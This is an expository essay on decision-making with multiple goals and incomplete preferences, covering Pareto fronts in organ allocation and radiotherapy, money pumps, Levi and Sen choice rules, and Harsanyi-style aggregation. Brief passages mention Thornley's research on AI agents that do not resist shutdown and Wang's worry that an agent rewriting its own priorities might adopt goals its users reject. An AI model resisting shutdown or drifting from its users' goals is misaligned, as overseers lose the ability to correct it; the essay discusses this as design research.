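The program could now ask a second question, about A and B. If every weight between 0.4 and 1 is equally likely, a council that skips this question should choose A, which has an average utility of 7.60, compared with 7.40 for B. Asking it would raise the average to 7.96, so the question is worth asking if the council values the time and effort involved at less than 0.36 points.

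Asking during the search also saves computing time, because the program stops exploring regions the person has ruled out. Lust tested the method on delivery routes with up to 200 cities and six goals, and reports better results than an ordinary Pareto search in much less time. But a shorter list gives the program fewer good routes to build on, so Lust had to adapt the search to compensate.

The method can miss the best plan if the council does not judge plans by a weighted sum. Suppose it instead judges them by the smaller of speed and half the clean-air score. It would prefer B to both D and A, and so would end up with B. But its best plan is C, which the program dropped after the first answer without asking about it. A mistaken answer can also remove the best plan for good. Such mistakes are most likely when two plans are almost equally attractive, and then they do little harm. If w is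 0.45, for example, a council that wrongly says D loses only half a point. If the person has no preference between the two plans, a forced answer is harder to interpret, because the program will still treat it as evidence about the weights.

In other interactive methods, a person may set a target score for each goal and have the program look for the closest match, or say which goals should improve and which may get worse. These answers don't have to imply fixed weights.

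### Dividing organs between patients

Some of the best evidence from real decisions comes from organ transplants in the United States. When a donated liver becomes available, a policy has to determine how far it may travel to reach a sicker patient. Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, compared seven kinds of policy by simulation. Some divide the country into districts, and others draw circles around the donor's hospital. One ranks most patients by a single score:

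priority = medical urgency − λ × distance to the donor's hospital

If λ is 0, distance doesn't matter. As λ rises, more livers stay near where they were donated. The team ran each policy 20 times on waiting lists and organ arrivals from 2010 and 2011. They recorded deaths, transplants, travel and how much regions differed in how sick patients were at transplant.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes the result as hundreds of configurations on trade-off curves, which show which policies are dominated by others. Once λ is fixed, the formula automatically ranks the patients for every new liver, so people trade deaths against fairness and travel when they choose λ. Bertsimas and colleagues left that choice to the policy community.

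The policy with the lowest overall mortality in the study was a continuous score that used machine learning to estimate each patient's urgency. Kasiske, Pyke and Snyder (2020), in *Continuous distribution as an organ allocation framework*, considered it an open question whether the transplant community would accept such a "black box". Acceptability was not one of the simulated outcomes, so the curves gave no evidence on this question.

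They also warn that the simulator reliably predicts only the direction of a change. In 2013, a new rule gave very sick patients access to livers from a wider area. The simulator had predicted that their transplant rate would rise by 46%, but it rose by 36%. For patients in the most urgent category, the simulator got even the direction of the change in death rate wrong. It predicted a rise from 458 to 502 deaths per 100 years of waiting, but the real rate fell from 542 to 396. A small gap between two policies on a simulated front may therefore not reflect a real difference.

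A committee used trade-off curves to write a national policy for allocating donated lungs. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, explain that committees had previously worked by trial and error, proposing a policy, waiting for the simulation, discussing the results and trying again. The kidney system took a decade and well over 30 simulated options. For lungs, the team trained a model to predict the simulator's output, so committee members could name the outcomes they wanted and see almost at once which weights would come closest.

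The committee's proposal used critical values from the curves for two of its goals, efficient placement of organs and priority for children. The policy took effect on 9 March 2023. The team's simulations project about 20% fewer deaths on the waiting list, or 62 fewer a year, while an independent simulation projects 40% fewer, or 87 fewer a year.

This case shows that people who want different things can use a front to agree on a policy. It is weaker evidence that the front improved their choice, because no other committee worked on the same problem without one. The projected benefit also comes from the whole policy, including the removal of the old geographic boundaries, so a committee working by trial and error might have achieved some of it.

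### Planning radiotherapy

Radiotherapy allows a more controlled comparison, because planners can prepare two plans for the same patient. A plan has to give the tumour a high dose and spare the organs around it. In conventional planning, the planner sets priorities, runs the software, looks at the result and adjusts. With Pareto navigation, the software first computes a set of plans that represent the trade-offs. The planner then moves between them, for example to see how much protecting a salivary gland would reduce the dose to the tumour. The software can blend the doses of neighbouring plans, so the planner isn't limited to the computed plans.

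One study compared navigation with conventional planning for 20 patients with head and neck cancer who had already been treated using conventional plans made by experienced staff. Less experienced planners used navigation to make a new plan for each patient. The researchers compared planning time, doses and the estimated risk of complications, and two specialist doctors rated the plans without knowing how each had been made. In another trial, doctors navigated the plans themselves for 12 patients with brain tumours and 10 with prostate cancer. Studies generally find that planners using navigation reach an acceptable plan within tens of minutes, and one study of rotating-beam treatment found that the quality of the doses was comparable to that of conventional plans.

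The head and neck comparison changed both the planner and the method, so it can't isolate the effect of navigation. It was still a demanding test, because less experienced planners had to match experienced ones. The doctors in these studies worked with only one set of precomputed plans for each patient, so the studies can't show whether spacing, hypervolume or directed coverage gives people the most useful short list. To test that, researchers would have to give similar people different lists from the same front and compare what they choose.

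## Agents that never settle the trade-off

A doctor who moves back and forth between radiotherapy plans usually ends up wanting one of them, but some agents never reach a preference. Suppose the council knows what each of its plans would do and has consulted everyone it meant to consult. It has nothing more to learn but still can't say how much speed a point of clean air is worth, and it has to act anyway.

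### Incomplete preferences

The notation x ≽ y means that the agent considers x at least as good as y. An agent's preferences are complete if at least one of x ≽ y and y ≽ x holds for every pair of options x and y. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between x and y. If neither holds, the agent has what Thornley calls a preferential gap in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023). An agent with even one such gap has incomplete preferences.

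Gaps and indifference look the same in a single choice, because in both cases the agent may pick either option. Philosophers tell them apart with the small-improvement test. Suppose the council has no preference between plan A, which scores 10 for speed and 2 for clean air, and plan D, which scores 2 for speed and 10 for clean air. Engineers then raise A's clean-air score to 3, and the council prefers this new version, A+, to A. If A and D were equally good, A+ would also have to be better than D. If the council still has no preference between A+ and D, then A and D are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

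Chang (2017) applies the test to two desserts in *Hard Choices*. You taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Whipped cream improves the pie, but it still tastes no better to you than the sorbet. Chang adds that the improvement has to be in the respect being compared. A banknote under the pie would make it better to receive, but wouldn't help test how the two desserts compare in taste.

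Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, prove that such preferences can still have a precise numerical form. If an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility apart from completeness, there is a set U of utility functions such that, for any lotteries p and q,

p ≽ q exactly when the average of u under p is at least the average of u under q, for every u in U

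The theorem requires the possible prizes to form a compact metric space, as any finite list does. The set U is also essentially unique. Adding a mixture of two functions already in U would not change the preferences that U represents, because whenever both functions rank a pair of options the same way, the mixture does too.

Suppose U contains every weighted sum that gives speed a weight between 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.2, D leads A by 8.4 to 3.6, and at 0.8, A leads by the same margin, so the council doesn't rank them. A's clean-air score would have to rise from 2 to 8 for A to be at least as good as D at every weight in the range. Kreps's diner also has several utility functions but, unlike the council, expects to learn which one applies.

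Gambles on incommensurable options are also disputed. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two envelopes holds plan A and which holds plan D, and someone adds a small improvement to whatever is in the left envelope. Each envelope has an even chance of holding either plan, so the left one seems better. But whichever way the coin lands, the council must compare an improved A with D or an improved D with A, and it ranks neither pair. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that the council must prefer the left envelope, because it offers the same chances of better outcomes. Dubra and colleagues' formula gives the same answer, since every function in U has a higher average for the left envelope.

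### Sen's rule and Levi's rule

An agent with gaps may have no option that is at least as good as all the others, so it needs another rule for choosing. Amartya Sen's rule allows any option that the agent does not consider strictly worse than another available option:

Sen's set = { x : the agent strictly prefers no available y to x }

Levi (1986) also argues that a rational choice need not be optimal, but allows fewer options. In Levi's account, the agent has several permissible ways of valuing its options, and may choose only an option that is best under at least one of them:

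Levi's set = { x : for some permissible u, u(x) ≥ u(y) for every available y }

Plan C separates the two rules. With weights on speed from 0.2 to 0.8, the plans have these values:

| Plan | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.6 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| B | 6.4 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| C | 7.2 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| D | 8.4 | 6.0 | 3.6 |

C scores higher than A and B at a weight of 0.2, and higher than D at 0.8. The council therefore prefers no plan to C, so Sen's rule allows C. But C is unsupported, so it isn't best at any weight, and Levi's rule forbids it. If the council also considered it permissible to judge plans by the smaller of speed and half the clean-air score, Levi's rule would allow C too.

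Levi also requires that any mixture of permissible valuations be permissible. Without this requirement, a council that accepted only the weights 0.2 and 0.8 could choose D or A but not B, because B ranks second or third at both weights. Mixing the two valuations equally gives a weight of 0.5, at which B is best, but no mixture makes C best.

Someone who favours C can fairly ask the council to name a better plan, and the council cannot name one that beats C at every exchange rate. It can reply that at any given rate, some other plan does better than C. This reply works only if every reasonable valuation is a weighted sum.

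Levi's rule also needs more information than Sen's. Jitendranath (2024), in *Optimization and Beyond*, points out that Levi's relies on numerical valuations that one can mix, while Sen's needs only pairwise comparisons. Jitendranath nevertheless rejects Sen's rule, arguing that when incompleteness leaves an agent with no best option, being unbeaten does not justify choosing an option. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the exact conditions under which the test reveals incompleteness, and conclude more hopefully that it need not reveal any obstacle to rational choice.

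Sen has also suggested treating unranked options as equally good, provided no other option is better. This does no harm in a single choice, but over a series of choices the agent can lose something it values.

### A money pump

Suppose the council holds the rights to plan A, and a developer offers to swap them for the rights to D. The council has no preference between the two, so it accepts. The developer then offers a worse version of A, with scores of (9, 2), in return for D. The council has no preference here either, so it accepts again. It started with (10, 2) and now has (9, 2), which is worse at every permissible weight.

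This is a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) uses such cases to test supposed requirements of rationality. On this test, a requirement gains support if an otherwise rational agent that violates it would end up paying for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance which decisions it would face.

The loss in this example is possible but not inevitable. If the council tossed a coin over each offer, it would end up with (9, 2) a quarter of the time. The developer could also repeat the offers, taking one point of speed each time, until the council held (5, 2). The council would then refuse to swap D for (4, 2), because D is at least as good at every permissible weight and better at all but one. The council can lose more when the gap in its preferences is wider.

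An agent with cyclic preferences is in a worse position than the council. If it prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, it will want to make every swap. The council can refuse either offer without acting against any preference. Thornley's solution is never to choose anything worse than an option already turned down. Having given up A for D, the council must therefore refuse (9, 2).

Thornley proves that this rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which swaps are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent gives up x and must then choose between y and z. If it prefers x to y, the rule tells it to take z. Taking z would go against its preferences only if it preferred y to z. But then, by transitivity, it would prefer x to both, and an agent that foresaw this choice would not have given up x.

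Thornley argues that if the agent didn't know which choices were coming, any loss results from its ignorance, not from the gaps in its preferences. This also matters for the other axioms of expected utility, because Gustafsson's money pumps for them assume that preferences are complete. Wald's results on admissible procedures don't replace those arguments because, as Thornley notes, they also assume complete preferences over outcomes.

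Gustafsson objects to such policies because they make the agent's choice depend on the past. A council that once held A must refuse to swap D for (9, 2), while a council that started with D may accept, though both face the same offer. If rationality concerns only what lies ahead, this difference is hard to justify. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, replies that this dependence doesn't matter to someone designing an artificial agent, who needs to know only whether the agent can make a plan and stick to it. That reply is enough for Thornley's purpose, which is to train AI agents with incomplete preferences so that they do not resist being shut down, but it does not refute Gustafsson's claim about rationality.

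### A committee with vetoes

An agent can also avoid the pump by swapping only when it has a positive reason to. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) describes an agent as a committee of "subagents", each with its own utility function and a veto. In the council's case, one subagent wants speed and the other wants clean air. The speed subagent vetoes the swap of A for D, so the council keeps A.

On this interpretation, having no preference means keeping what one has. Wentworth shows that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. The smallest number of members needed is the preferences' order dimension. Two members are enough to reproduce dominance among the council's plans, because there are two scores. Wentworth's main example is a financial market, which has no single utility function because its choices depend on how past trades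 have divided wealth among the traders.

Vetoes protect the council from the first money pump but expose it to another loss. Suppose the developer offers to replace A with D, and would then offer to replace D with A+, which scores (10, 3). The member who wants speed vetoes the first swap. The council therefore keeps A and misses A+, which one member considers better and the other considers at least as good.

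Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, use this weakness to argue against Wentworth's earlier view. Their example is a pizza that the two of them share. Each has a veto over any change of topping, and they value three of the toppings as follows:

| Topping | Wentworth | Lorell |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Wentworth vetoes a move from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes a move from anchovy to pepperoni, yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They can do better by signing a contract in advance that has each give up a veto with some probability.

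For example, suppose they start with mushroom a third of the time and anchovy the rest. Someone offers to replace any mushroom pizza with anchovy, and then any anchovy pizza with pepperoni. If both gave up their vetoes, they would always get pepperoni, and Lorell's average utility would fall from 2.33 to 2. So Wentworth gives up the first veto for certain, and Lorell gives up the second with probability 1/3. They still get anchovy two-thirds of the time, but the remaining third is now pepperoni instead of mushroom, which raises each one's average utility by a third of a point.

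Wentworth and Lorell argue that any agent that prefers one option to another, but ranks neither against a third, can gain by filling in the gaps in its preferences, at random if necessary. If no three options fit this pattern, one can sort the options into groups, with no preferences within a group and a clear order between groups. Numbering the groups from worst to best then gives a utility function. They conclude that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must maximise utility.

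Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument and list its weak points. The argument assumes that the members consider only the next swap when they trade, but think far ahead when they sign the contract. The members must also agree about which offers are likely, or there may be no contract that both find attractive. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that combining short-sighted trades with a far-sighted contract is realistic when a designer, or evolution, shapes the preferences of an agent that later acts without foresight.

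### Remembering and looking ahead

The contract helps only because the committee follows a poor rule. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proposes a better one, Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent compares whole plans instead of single swaps. It finds the plans that are acceptable now, rules out any that are worse than a plan available earlier, and picks any of the rest.

The rule builds on one in Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Bradley's agent discards every option that it likes less than another, then any remaining option that it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. The second step matters only if the agent's preferences are not transitive, which Bradley thinks rationality allows.

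A council that starts with A could end up with the following plans:

| How the council treats unranked plans | Offered D, then (9, 2) | Offered D, then (10, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts or refuses any swap between them | A, D or (9, 2) | A, D or (10, 3) |
| Keeps what it has | A | A |
| Follows Petersen's rule | A or D | D or (10, 3) |

A council that follows Petersen's rule never ends up with a plan worse than one it knew it could have had. It therefore already gets the benefit that Wentworth and Lorell's contract was meant to provide, without filling in any gaps in its preferences.

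In practice, the council may not know what the developer will offer next. Suppose there is only an even chance that anyone will offer A+ for D. Swapping A for D is then a gamble between D and A+, with average scores of (6, 6.5). At a weight of 0.2 on speed, the gamble is worth 6.4 and A is worth 3.6. At 0.8, the gamble is worth 6.1 and A is worth 8.4. The council may therefore keep A, though half the time it will miss a chance to get A+. It may regret this, but keeping A was better on one of its permissible valuations, so the choice was not worse by its own standards.

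Petersen proves that the rule protects the agent under uncertainty as well as certainty, however complicated the decisions are. If the agent picks an acceptable plan at each step, the proof assumes that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The proof doesn't need this assumption if the agent works backwards from its final decisions. In all cases, the agent's preferences must stay the same.

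Wentworth raised a different objection in the discussion that followed. Once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan, so the gaps in its preferences seem to disappear at the first step. Petersen replied that picking an option does not show that one prefers it. A hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water may set off towards the hay. An observer can then predict where it will end up, but the mule could just as well have gone to the water, and it might do so next time.

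Petersen's reply shows that an agent can keep the gaps in its preferences without being exploited. But Wentworth correctly describes how the agent behaves after it has chosen a plan, which matters to anyone who has to deal with it from then on.

Unforeseen options can force an agent to choose as if it had a preference where it has none. If the council swaps A for D and the developer then unexpectedly offers (9, 2), the council must refuse under the rule, though it has no preference between D and the new offer. Petersen proves a limit on this effect, assuming that comparability is transitive, so that an agent that can compare x with y and y with z can also compare x with z. The options then fall into separate classes, and the agent always remains free to choose between the best options from each class.

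The council does not satisfy this assumption, because it can compare both A and D with a terrible plan that scores (0, 0) but cannot compare A with D. Thornley's proposed AI agents satisfy it if they can compare all outcomes that last equally long, because they never compare outcomes of different lengths, however good or bad those outcomes are. Petersen's limit therefore fits these agents better than it fits people, who can usually choose between two options if one is improved enough.

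### Ignorance or parity

All of this assumes that the gaps are real. Some philosophers think that one option is always better than the other, or the two are equal, and that people facing hard choices don't know which. Wang calls this epistemicism and describes it as a minority view. Epistemicists can answer the small-improvement test by saying that the council is entitled to say it doesn't know whether A+ is better than D, but not that A+ *isn't* better. The test needs that stronger claim to show that A and D aren't equal.

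Chang replies that people have authority over some comparisons. If the question is which dessert tastes better to you right now, you have little left to find out. To allow for small errors of judgement, Chang improves the pie further, with two dollops of cream and extra cinnamon, and argues that you may still judge it no better than the sorbet. Chang concludes that some hard choices don't come from ignorance, and that others may not either.

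Wang uses the example of Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Even if he could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, the choice would still seem hard. But this example is less decisive than it looks, because an epistemicist can say that the student would still not know how much each result mattered. Chang's dessert example is better because it leaves less room for a hidden fact about value.

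The disagreement affects what an agent should do. If there is a true weight but the council doesn't know it, and considers every weight from 0.2 to 0.8 equally likely, it can use the average, 0.5. It should then choose B, prefer A+ to D, and pay for research that might reveal the true weight. If there is no true weight, research can't find one, and the council has no reason to favour 0.5 over any other weight in that range.

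Chang accepts that neither option is better and that they aren't equal, but holds that they can still be compared. On Chang's view they are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. The difference between two options is zero when they are equal, and favours one of them when that one is better. When they are on a par, the difference is not zero, but it favours neither. The sorbet is sharp and refreshing and the pie is warm and sweet, so they differ a good deal in the pleasure they give, though neither gives more.

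Chang gives two main reasons for preferring parity to incomparability. First, people sometimes deliberate over a hard choice and conclude, apparently rationally, that they have most reason to take one option, which would be puzzling if their reasons gave no basis for comparing the options. Second, if two options were truly incomparable, reason could not guide the choice and selecting one would be arbitrary, yet people seem to choose careers and places to live as rational agents. A defender of Sen's rule can resist the second reason, because the rule determines which options an agent may choose even when the agent can't compare them.

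Whether A and D are on a par or incomparable makes little difference to the formal results, because in both cases the council has no preference that holds under every permissible valuation. It does affect how the council may choose. According to Wang, Chang thinks that tossing a coin between options on a par is never quite appropriate. Wang thinks it is fine for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but not for Sartre's student.

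### Identifying a hard choice

Wang argues that AI agents built to optimise cannot recognise incommensurable options. An agent that maximises a weighted sum either ranks two options or treats them as equal, so it cannot represent them as incommensurable. An agent that computes a Pareto set cannot identify incommensurable options either, because two options can both belong to the set whether they are equal, incommensurable or far apart in value. Wang gives the extreme example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Nobody finds this choice hard, but neither option dominates the other if cake is one of the goals.

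Three councils with the same plans, and so the same Pareto set, show the problem:

| Permissible weights on speed | A compared with D | A+ compared with D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | Equal, 6 to 6 | A+ better, 6.5 to 6 |
| 0.8 only | A better, 8.4 to 3.6 | A+ better, 8.6 to 3.6 |
| Anything from 0.2 to 0.8 | Unranked | Unranked |

Wang is right that nobody could tell these councils apart by their Pareto sets. The set depends only on the scores, so information about preferences has to come from somewhere else.

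Past choices are unreliable evidence of what people prefer. Someone who goes to Lisbon may prefer it to Barcelona, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it by thinking the choice over. Wang therefore doubts that a system trained on people's choices can learn which ones they found hard. Checking whether an AI agent gives two actions nearly equal probabilities doesn't help either, because the agent may value them equally or be uncertain which is better. Thornley avoids the difficulty by defining an agent as lacking a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random, which repeated choices can reveal. This definition works for predicting an agent's behaviour, but not for finding out whether a person was torn or merely unsure.

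As a remedy, Wang suggests an ensemble of reward models that weight the goals slightly differently. If every model ranks the same option highest, the agent prefers it. If the rankings differ, the agent treats the choice as hard. A small improvement to one option usually won't bring the rankings into line, so the ensemble passes the small-improvement test. Wang takes the idea from the philosophers Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare an undecided person to a jury whose members each hold a permissible ranking. Wang has not built the ensemble, but a theorem by Dubra and colleagues supports the design. It shows that a set of utility functions that must agree can represent any incomplete preferences that meet the theorem's conditions.

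The ensemble can also fail to identify options that are equally good. With two goals, if even two models use different weights, they can both declare a tie only between options with identical scores on both goals. The agent would therefore report many trivial choices as hard, including some where a person would be indifferent.

The designer also has to decide how widely the weights may vary. If they range from 0.45 to 0.55, raising A's clean-air score from 2 to 4 is enough to put it ahead of D. If they range from 0.2 to 0.8, the score has to reach 8. By setting the range, the designer decides in advance which choices the agent will find hard, and may have no better grounds for a precise range than for a precise weight.

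### Resolving a hard choice

An agent that identifies a hard choice can ask a person, pick at random or try to resolve the choice, which for Wang means coming to prefer one option through deliberation. Asking a person is often impractical. A self-driving car that handed over every hard choice would be useless and possibly dangerous. Picking at random is quick, but it disconnects what the agent does from its values, so it may be harder to hold the agent responsible for the result.

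Wang doubts that AI agents can take the third course. People can change what they care about, and Sartre's student might have become a different person by making up his mind. Wang knows of no technology that lets an AI agent revise its objectives in the same way. Some systems adjust their own reward models, but under higher-level rules that people designed for their own purposes.

This argument is weaker than Wang's argument about Pareto sets. It rests on a judgement about existing technology, which Wang accepts may change. It also relies heavily on where an agent's capacity to change came from, but people did not design their own capacity for deliberation either. Wang answers that human deliberation does not usually serve the purposes of some higher being. That answer is about whose preference the agent ends up with, not whether it can form one.

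Even if AI agents could resolve hard choices, Wang is unsure whether people should want them to. An agent that can rewrite its priorities to settle a choice might adopt goals that its users would reject, and its decisions would be harder to explain. People may also want to make some trade-offs themselves, however well a machine could make them.

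## When the goals belong to different people

So far, one agent has held all the goals. Edgeworth and Pareto had a different setting in mind, in which each score measures one person's utility. Dominance works as before, but a trade-off now means one person loses so that another can gain. These people can also disagree about the facts, lie about what they want or walk away from a deal, unlike the subagents on Wentworth's committee, which are parts of a single agent.

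People can receive the same results and still value them differently. In *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019), friends choose a holiday by cost, distance from the beach, hours of sunshine and number of museums nearby. They will all go on the same holiday, so they can agree to drop any option dominated on those four scores. Each friend then ranks the rest by their own utility function. The problem is harder when people receive different results, because a plan that is the only undominated one for one person may be dominated for another.

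### Harsanyi's theorem

A group that wants to rank all its options has to combine its members' utilities somehow. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave conditions under which it must use a weighted sum. The options are lotteries over a finite list of outcomes, and everyone accepts the same probabilities. The theorem makes three assumptions:

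1. Each member ranks lotteries by expected utility.
2. The group also ranks lotteries by expected utility.
3. If every member considers lottery p at least as good as lottery q, so does the group.

The group's utility function must then have the form

u₀(x) = θ₁u₁(x) + θ₂u₂(x) + … + θₙuₙ(x) + γ

where no weight θᵢ is negative and the constant γ has no effect on the ranking.

The proof starts with the list of members' expected utilities for each lottery. By the third assumption, the group must be indifferent between two lotteries with the same list, so its utility depends only on the list. Under expected utility, an even mixture of two lotteries has a utility halfway between theirs, both for each member and for the group. The group's utility must therefore be linear in the members' utilities, which makes it a weighted sum of them plus a constant. Because the group never goes against a unanimous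 preference, no weight needs to be negative.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out that each person's utility function is fixed only up to a choice of scale. If we double all of Alice's utilities and halve her weight, the group's ranking stays the same. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until someone decides how to compare a unit of Alice's utility with a unit of Bob's.

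Amartya Sen and John Weymark also object that these utilities describe how people rank gambles, which may differ from how well off those people are, so adding up the utilities need not be utilitarianism. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory offered one, so the dispute is about words.

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised a more practical objection to the second assumption. Suppose there is one dose of a medicine and two patients, Alice and Bob, who need it equally. With equal weights, giving it to Alice, giving it to Bob and tossing a coin all have the same value. Many people would say that the coin toss is better because it gives both patients a chance. But a group that prefers the coin toss can't be ranking lotteries by expected utility, because a mixture of two equally good options has the same expected utility as either one.

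### Members who cannot rank every option

Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, extend the result to people with gaps in their preferences. They represent each member, and the group, by a set of utility functions that must agree, as Dubra and colleagues do. Under a technical condition, the group respects its members' unanimous preferences exactly when every function in its set has the form

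u₀ = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ + γ, with each uᵢ taken from member i's set

The weights and the choice of uᵢ can differ from one of the group's functions to the next.

This leaves the group a lot of freedom. Suppose two councillors both accept any weight on speed from 0.2 to 0.8, so neither ranks plan A against plan D. The council may still adopt 0.8 as its only weight and rank A above D. A group can also rank fewer pairs than its members do. Even if they all have complete preferences, the group may rank only the pairs on which they agree, as the Pareto filter does.

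Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, propose a further principle that stops a group from being more certain than all its members. If no member considers p at least as good as q, the group must not either. They prove that the group must then use every combination of its members' utility functions, giving each combination some set of weights. They assume there is at least one pair of outcomes that everyone ranks the same way under all their functions. The two councillors would have to keep the whole range from 0.2 to 0.8 and leave A and D unranked. But if one were certain of 0.8 and the other of 0.2, there would be only one combination, and the council could settle on 0.5.

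### When people disagree about probabilities

Suppose a robot will see the colour of a cake and then divide it between Alice and Bob. Neither cares about the colour, and each has a utility equal to the square root of their share. Alice thinks the cake will be red with probability 0.9, and Bob thinks it will be green with probability 0.9. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) use a similar example in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* to show why fixed weights fail.

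If the robot gives Alice and Bob fixed weights of 0.5 each, it cuts the cake in half whatever its colour, and each gets a utility of √0.5, or about 0.707. Both would prefer it to give the whole cake to whoever predicted the colour, because each then expects a utility of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 by their own probabilities. Other fixed weights can't match this for both people, because the robot would still divide red and green cakes in the same way, so one person would always get half or less, and a utility of at most 0.707.

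The robot can do slightly better still. Let r be Alice's share of a red cake and g her share of a green one. Before anyone sees the cake, the equally weighted sum of expected utilities is

0.5 × [0.9√r + 0.1√g] + 0.5 × [0.1√(1 − r) + 0.9√(1 − g)]

The first bracket uses Alice's probabilities and the second uses Bob's. The terms for a red cake are

0.45√r + 0.05√(1 − r)

If the cake is red, the robot should therefore give Alice nine times Bob's weight. If it is green, Bob should get nine times hers. The person who predicted the colour receives 98.8% of the cake:

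| Rule | Share for the better predictor | Expected utility for each, by their own probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal weights | 50% | 0.707 |
| Whole cake to the better predictor | 100% | 0.900 |
| Weights multiplied by probabilities | 98.8% | 0.906 |

The last rule beats the second because the first small share is worth a lot to someone who would otherwise have nothing, and the winner loses very little by giving it up.

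Desai and colleagues prove a general version for any number of steps. If the agent may choose at random, a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some starting weights wⱼ, it always maximises a weighted sum in which person j's current weight is proportional to

wⱼ × (the probability person j gave to everything the agent has observed so far)

The agent must also calculate each person's expected utility using that person's own probabilities. The weights change in the same way as probabilities under Bayes' rule. It is as if a hidden coin toss had put the agent either in the world as Alice describes it, where it serves Alice, or in the world as Bob describes it, where it serves Bob. Each observation can make one of these worlds more likely. If Alice and Bob have the same probabilities, every observation multiplies both weights by the same number, so their ratio stays fixed, as in Harsanyi's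 theorem.

Small differences in accuracy can have a large effect on each person's share. Suppose the robot divides ten cakes, and Alice and Bob keep the same probabilities for each one. If six are red and four are green, Alice's weight for the tenth cake is 81 times Bob's, and she gets 99.98% of it, even though she also misjudged how common red cakes were, by less than Bob did.

Desai and colleagues also tested the rule on a simulated frozen lake. One person wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always worked. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed each move failed with probability 0.2. When moves always worked, the agent first headed for goal 2, but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. On a slippery lake, its first move failed. The person who wanted goal 1 had considered failure impossible, so their weight immediately and permanently fell to zero.

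People who lose their weight in this way may want to end the arrangement. In *Servant of Many Masters*, an earlier paper on the same result, Critch and Russell (2017) note that such contracts help only if people still honour them after the implicit bets are settled. This matters because their main motivation is to make sharing a powerful AI system more attractive to rival nations than racing to build their own.

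They also assume that Alice and Bob know each other's probabilities and still disagree. If the robot had to rely on what people told it, Alice could gain by claiming to think both colours equally likely. She would still get 96% of a red cake, and her share of a green one would rise from 1% to 24%. Her expected utility would rise from 0.906 to 0.931, while Bob's would fall to 0.806.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

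Alice and Bob both prefer the bet to an even split, but only because each thinks the other is wrong. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and argues that it gives an outsider no reason to do what both want (*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997 and published in 2015).

Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a richer neighbour. One group in the poor country hopes the old way of life will disappear and thinks the bridge will destroy it. Another group loves the old way of life and thinks the bridge will only make it a little more convenient. Both groups want the bridge, but they can't both be right about what it will do. Mongin concludes that an international organisation should not treat their agreement as a case for building it. The agreement isn't a reason to refuse either, since the groups want the bridge for opposite reasons. *Philippe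 Mongin*, a tribute to his work, gives another example, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident.

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) makes the objection more precise. It counts a change as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and a single set of probabilities could justify all those preferences. The cake bet fails this test because, under the rule with changing weights, Alice gains over an even split only if the probability of red is above 0.675, and Bob gains only if it is below 0.325. Someone who considers both colours equally likely would expect the rule to reduce each person's utility from 0.707 to 0.552.

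Agreements based on different tastes can pass. If Alice liked only red cake and Bob only green, giving red cakes to Alice and green ones to Bob would be better for both than splitting every cake, whatever the chance of red, as long as both colours were possible. Gilboa and colleagues defend treating tastes and beliefs differently because tastes can't be wrong, whereas incompatible beliefs suggest that at least one person is mistaken. Mongin rejects some agreements even when nobody is mistaken about the facts. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor better off. One group wants only the first result and the other only the second, but both think the bridge is worthwhile overall. Mongin still denies that their agreement is binding. His argument is less convincing than the objection to bets, because many ordinary compromises give each side something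 it wants along with something it doesn't.

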